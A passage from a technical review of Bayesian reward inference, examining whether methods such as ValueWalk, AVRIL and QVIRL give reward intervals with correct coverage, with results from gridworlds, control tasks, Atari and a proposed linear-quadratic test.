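A learner can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper ones on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

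Repeated purchases make this mistake worse. Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities that each packet is better by 1, and assumes β = 2. If the cheap packet is actually better, the robot assigns the truth a probability of 12% after one purchase of the flashy packet and 1.8% after two.

Other limits on attention can have a similar effect. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates drivers with limited attention and fits a standard model that assumes unlimited attention to their routes. The inferred reward may then include a false bonus for driving over patches of ice.

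Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of mismatch in four gridworlds with lava. The simulated person always picked the best demonstration from a limited set, while the robot assumed a different set. When both sets contained the best demonstration, the robot was usually overconfident if its set was too small and underconfident if its set was too large.

These two errors cancel out on average if the person picks the same demonstration from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. For every case in which the wrong set hurts the robot, there is then an equally likely case in which it helps by the same amount. Freedman and colleagues prove this for regret and note that it holds for similar measures. It also holds for coverage, because the swap exchanges the robot's hits and misses under the right set with those under the wrong one, so average coverage is the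 same with either set.

The worst results came when the person couldn't choose the best demonstration and the person's and robot's sets of options each contained some that the other lacked. The average regret was 2.06 and the highest was 24.7. When the robot's set included all the person's options, the average was 0.23. In one extreme case, the person had two bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained only shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that the person liked both lava and long walks. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large set of options to make such reversals less likely.

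In a further test, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, perhaps because the word "goal" suggests a place to stop. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person instead demonstrated a long route through lava. From this, the robot inferred the wrong preferences, with a regret of 0.67. Its posterior was broader than it would have been if the robot had assumed the right set of routes, so a check for overconfidence based on entropy alone would have missed the error.

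## Tests in continuous control tasks

No one seems to have published a coverage rate for the reward in a control task such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. Researchers who use these tasks usually measure how well the learned policy performs and how well it predicts the expert's actions. A method can do well on both measures even if its intervals almost never contain the true reward.

### Why the gridworld test doesn't carry over

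In Lunar Lander, ValueWalk can't serve as the reference for the exact posterior, as it did in the gridworlds. The state consists of eight numbers, so ValueWalk has to represent the Q-values with a small neural network and can only sample rewards that the network can express. It also compares these rewards with the prior only at chosen transitions, which in these tests came from the demonstrations.

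QVIRL also departs from Bayes' rule in how it weights the prior. In a gridworld, its training objective balances the prior against the demonstrations as the rule requires, but in continuous tasks it evaluates the prior on small random batches. Bajgar and colleagues note that this loses the natural balance, so the user has to choose a weight for the prior. A weight four times too small has roughly the same effect as counting every demonstration four times. If the demonstrations dominate the prior, this halves the width of the intervals, and the coverage of a nominal 90% interval falls to 59%.

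A matched test also needs true rewards drawn from the learner's prior. Lunar Lander has one fixed reward function, which includes 100 for a landing and −100 for a crash. AVRIL's prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so both rewards are 100 standard deviations from the mean. QVIRL's prior starts with a standard deviation of 50, which Bajgar and colleagues chose to suit the size of the rewards. Training then adjusts it, but the coverage proof assumes a prior that doesn't depend on the demonstrations.

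The demonstrators are approximate too. Nobody can compute the optimal Q-values for Lunar Lander exactly, so a trained neural network serves as the expert. In the QVIRL tests, this expert applies the Boltzmann rule to its own estimated Q-values, with β = 3 in Lunar Lander, and QVIRL is given β. Any error in the estimates is a misspecification of unknown size. The demonstrations for AVRIL came from ready-made agents, and Chan and van der Schaar kept only every fifth or twentieth step. The CartPole agent learned a policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values, so there may be no β at which it follows the Boltzmann rule.

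One could still fix the reward and generate new demonstrations many times, but this would measure coverage only at that reward, where coverage can be far from 90% even with an exact posterior. Varying the reward takes a lot of computation, because each new reward requires training a new expert as well as running inference again. A ValueWalk run on these tasks took between 2 and 19 hours, so runs for 1,000 rewards would take one machine between 83 days and more than two years.

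### Returns and predicted actions

In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with AVRIL on three tasks: CartPole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright; Acrobot, in which a motor has to swing up a double pendulum; and Lunar Lander. They gave each method between 1 and 15 expert trajectories. With 15, both methods came close to the expert's return, but ValueWalk needed fewer trajectories to do so.

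The methods differ more clearly in the log-likelihood of held-out expert actions, which is the average logarithm of the probability that a method gave to the action the expert took. ValueWalk's score rose as it saw more trajectories, and its predictions became more certain. AVRIL's score rose consistently only in Lunar Lander, where it started at about −10. That corresponds to a probability of roughly 1 in 22,000, compared with 1 in 4 for guessing among the four actions. AVRIL's predictions also tended to become less certain with more data, which suggests that it overfitted when it had few trajectories.

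The QVIRL tests used Lunar Lander and Highway, a driving task that rewards speed and keeping to the right-hand lane and penalises crashes. Every method reached expert returns with 15 trajectories in Lunar Lander and 3 in Highway. QVIRL needed fewer trajectories than the other methods, and its results varied less between runs. It also predicted held-out actions well after a single demonstration.

Bajgar and colleagues also trained QVIRL on the screen images of two Atari games, using 20 expert trajectories per game. They compared it with AVRIL, with behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions without inferring a reward, and with IQ-Learn, which learns a single set of Q-values.

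| Method | Pong: return | Pong: log-likelihood | Space Invaders: return | Space Invaders: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 | −14.8 | 597 | −18.7 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.4 | 740 | −9.0 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.8 | 658 | −18.6 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.1 | 701 | −5.2 |

QVIRL's returns are close to IQ-Learn's, and its log-likelihoods are by far the best. This is partly because QVIRL averages over uncertain Q-values, which keeps its predicted probabilities away from zero, while the other methods predict from a single estimate.

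The log-likelihoods are still very low. Both games normally offer six actions, so random guessing would score −ln 6, or −1.79. If the figures are averages per action, every method in the table predicted the expert's actions worse than random guessing, although three of them won almost every point at Pong. This is possibly because several actions in Pong often have the same effect. An expert that follows the Boltzmann rule chooses among them at random, so a method that commits to one of them gets a much lower log-likelihood but the same return.

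### Why good scores don't establish coverage

The return in the ValueWalk tests doesn't depend on the reward intervals, because the learned policy takes the action with the highest median Q-value. AVRIL also derives its policy from its Q-values.

Even a policy computed from the inferred reward would be weak evidence that the learner's interval covers the true reward. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls. A learner whose interval runs from 0.2 to 0.4 misses that value but would balance the pole just as well, because any positive constant reward makes a longer episode better.

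In an experiment on hospital records, Chan and van der Schaar trained a second policy on the reward AVRIL inferred. It matched the doctors' actions slightly less well than AVRIL's own policy did. This supports the reward estimate but doesn't test the uncertainty around it.

Held-out log-likelihood depends on differences between Q-values, so, like any other test of behaviour, it can miss a wrong reward that still predicts the right actions. AVRIL's estimated state values stayed close to zero on the three-by-three grid where most of its reward intervals collapsed, but Bajgar and colleagues found that its action predictions were still consistent with the data.

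The width of the posterior also has very little effect on the score once the learner has a reasonable amount of data. Suppose a demonstrator with β = 1 makes 100 choices between two actions whose rewards differ by 1. Halving the standard deviation of the learner's posterior for this difference would again lower coverage to 59%, but would change the expected log-likelihood of the next choice by less than 0.001.

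In an active learning test in Lunar Lander, QVIRL started with one trajectory and then used its uncertainty to choose which of 100 states the expert should demonstrate from next. It learned much faster than when it picked states at random. This is good evidence that its uncertainty estimates distinguish more uncertain states from less uncertain ones. It doesn't show that the standard deviations are the right size, because a rule that picks the most uncertain state would make the same choice if all of them were halved.

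### Intervals for policy values

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Lars van der Laan, Aurélien Bibaut and Nathan Kallus, includes the simulation that comes closest to a coverage test with continuous states. Its intervals for policy values are designed to contain the true value 95% of the time in large samples, under any fixed truth.

The method assumes a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. This demonstrator follows a softmax rule like the Boltzmann formula, except that the values include future bonuses. The method requires a known discount factor and sets the temperature to 1, which fixes the units of the reward.

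Under this model, the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities can replace the unknown reward. An action taken 80% of the time gets a reward of ln 0.8 = −0.22, and one taken 5% of the time gets −3.0. With these rewards, the expected total including the bonuses is 0 in every state, so the softmax rule reproduces the demonstrator's probabilities. This substitute differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, so differences in value between two policies are correct even though the true reward remains unknown.

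The simulation has two continuous state variables, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The two targets are the value of a fixed policy and the value of a policy that adapts after the demonstrator loses one action. Each row of the table summarises 300 simulated data sets.

| Observed transitions | Coverage, fixed policy | Coverage, adapting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| 5,000 | 91.3% | 91.3% |
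| 10,000 | 97.0% | 94.3% |

If an interval's true coverage is 95%, its measured coverage has a standard error of 1.3 points, so both results at 10,000 are compatible with 95%. The 90.0% and the two 91.3% figures probably reflect true coverage below 95%.

These rates depend on a correction for the bias that flexible estimators introduce when they smooth the data. Without it, the estimates at 10,000 transitions were off by 0.082 and 0.064 on average. Intervals of the same width around the uncorrected estimates would have covered the true values only about 68% and 40% of the time. The neural networks in AVRIL and QVIRL can introduce smoothing errors too, and neither method has a comparable correction.

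The simulation is a matched test because the learner fits a choice model of the same form as the one that generated the choices. It tests values under the stand-in reward, so it does not give a coverage rate for the reward itself.

The same paper illustrates the difference with real data on 731 illnesses among employed men in a 1987 American survey. The men decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. To identify the reward, the analysis sets the reward for working without seeing a doctor to 0. With a discount factor of 0.90, the estimated reward for staying at home without seeing a doctor on the first day is 0.18, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.43. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 0.86, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.37. The two intervals barely overlap, and at most one of the discount factors can be right. The estimated change in value from ruling out doctor's visits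 in the first three days is similar under both discount factors, at 0.38 and 0.41 respectively.

### Known costs in simulated human movement

Researchers who study human movement call the same problem inverse optimal control. They infer cost weights, such as how much a person minds effort, and often check their methods on simulated people with known weights.

*Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (2021) simulates reaching for a target, with costs for effort and for speed or acceleration left at the end. The maximum-likelihood estimates were close to the true weights over a wide range of settings. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (2023) adds a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a navigation task. It uses 100 random sets of parameters for each task, with 50 trajectories per set, and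 measures the relative error of the estimates. Relative error alone doesn't show whether an interval around the estimate covers the true value, because coverage also depends on the interval's width. If the error is 10%, an interval that extends 20% to each side covers the true value, but one that extends 5% misses it.

Some of these studies compute full posteriors. *Inferring perceptual decision making parameters from behavior in production and reproduction tasks* (2021) plots them beside the true cost parameters for three settings, too few to estimate a coverage rate. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) draws 20,000 posterior samples for each of 100 random parameter sets and compares the posterior means with the true parameters. The same samples could be used to estimate a coverage rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

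*Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025) measures coverage for parameters that describe how simulated people move around a room. Calibration improved when the neural network trained on 30,000 simulations instead of 3,000. The simulated people followed the assumed model in both cases, so the improvement came from a better approximation of the posterior. The result is relevant to any method that uses a neural network for this approximation, although the parameters here are not obviously cost weights.

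Real movement can be ambiguous in a way that gridworlds leave out, because someone who follows a moving target sluggishly may dislike effort or may see the target poorly. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* therefore infers perceptual uncertainty together with the cost of control. A learner that assumed perfect eyesight would probably attribute some of the sluggishness to effort, and its interval for the cost of control could miss the true value.

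### A test with linear dynamics and quadratic costs

A coverage test for control is feasible if the task is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose x is a cart's position relative to a target, and each action u moves the cart to x + u. The reward for each step is −(qx² + ru²), where q is the weight on distance and r is the weight on effort.

The lowest possible discounted cost from position x is Px², where P is the positive solution of

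$$P = q + \frac{\gamma r P}{r+\gamma P}$$

The optimal Q-value is then a quadratic function of u, and its exponential has the shape of a normal distribution. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator therefore draws its action from

$$u \sim \mathcal{N}(-Kx,\; v), \qquad K = \frac{\gamma P}{r+\gamma P}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{2\beta\,(r+\gamma P)}$$

With q = r = 1, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the demonstrator corrects 59% of the distance on average, and its actions have a variance of 0.21. In this task, the two weights can be recovered exactly from K and v if β and γ are known:

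$$r = \frac{1-K}{2\beta v}, \qquad q = \frac{K\,(K+1/\gamma-1)}{2\beta v}$$

The test could run as follows.

1. Draw q and r from a prior, for example with their logarithms uniform between ln 0.1 and ln 10.
2. Compute K and v and simulate the demonstrator for 100 steps.
3. Calculate the exact posterior on a fine grid of candidate weights, and run the approximate method on the same data.
4. Check the 90% intervals for q, r and q/r, and repeat with 1,000 draws.

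The grid's dynamics never change, so K and v need to be computed only once. An ordinary computer could then calculate all 1,000 exact posteriors within minutes, which would provide the reference that Lunar Lander lacks.

The experimenter can then change the demonstrator. The table gives approximate coverage of 90% intervals when both true weights are 1 and the demonstrations dominate the prior. The calculation uses a normal approximation for the logarithms of the weights.

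| Learner's error | Steps | q | r | q/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 or 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Assumes β = 1.2, truth is 1 | 100 | 84% | 82% | 90% |
| Assumes β = 1.2, truth is 1 | 1,000 | 43% | 29% | 90% |
| Assumes γ = 0.9, truth is 0.8 | 100 | 84% | 90% | 88% |
| Assumes γ = 0.9, truth is 0.8 | 1,000 | 43% | 90% | 67% |

Using the wrong β scales both weights by the same factor. With the wrong discount factor, the learner infers the correct effort weight but estimates the distance weight at about 0.83, because the short-sighted demonstrator hurries less. A robot that plans with these inferred weights at γ = 0.9 incurs only about 0.2% more than the minimum cost. Its return would look almost perfect even though the interval for q would miss the true value more than half the time.

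In larger versions, the demonstrations may not determine all the cost weights. With two state variables and one action, they determine two gains and one variance. A general quadratic cost has four weights, including one for the product of the two state variables, so one combination of them stays unknown. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps* (2026) describes the same problem in a system with random jumps, where its algorithms match the expert's gain but may return different weights.

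Removing the product term leaves three weights. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) uses three weights in 100 trials, drawing each uniformly between 0 and 1 and rescaling the weight vector to a fixed length. It measures the error of the estimated weights, and computing a posterior in each trial would allow the same design to measure coverage. It also adds noise to the recorded positions and actions, which the likelihood above does not model. *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem* (2023) derives a posterior sampler for linear systems with quadratic costs. The sampler accounts for measurement noise and draws from standard distributions at each step.

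Testing QVIRL this way would require a discrete set of actions, for instance 21 evenly spaced moves, with the exact Q-values recomputed numerically for those moves. Its prior can match the task closely. If q and r are independent and normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, negative weights are extremely rare, and the reward is a Gaussian process with covariance

$$0.04\,\big(x^2 x'^2 + u^2 u'^2\big)$$

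between the points (x, u) and (x′, u′). QVIRL already uses Gaussian-process priors in continuous tasks, so it could take this one with a little extra variance for numerical stability. The user would still have to choose the weight on the prior, and the exact posterior would show which weight gives intervals of the right width.
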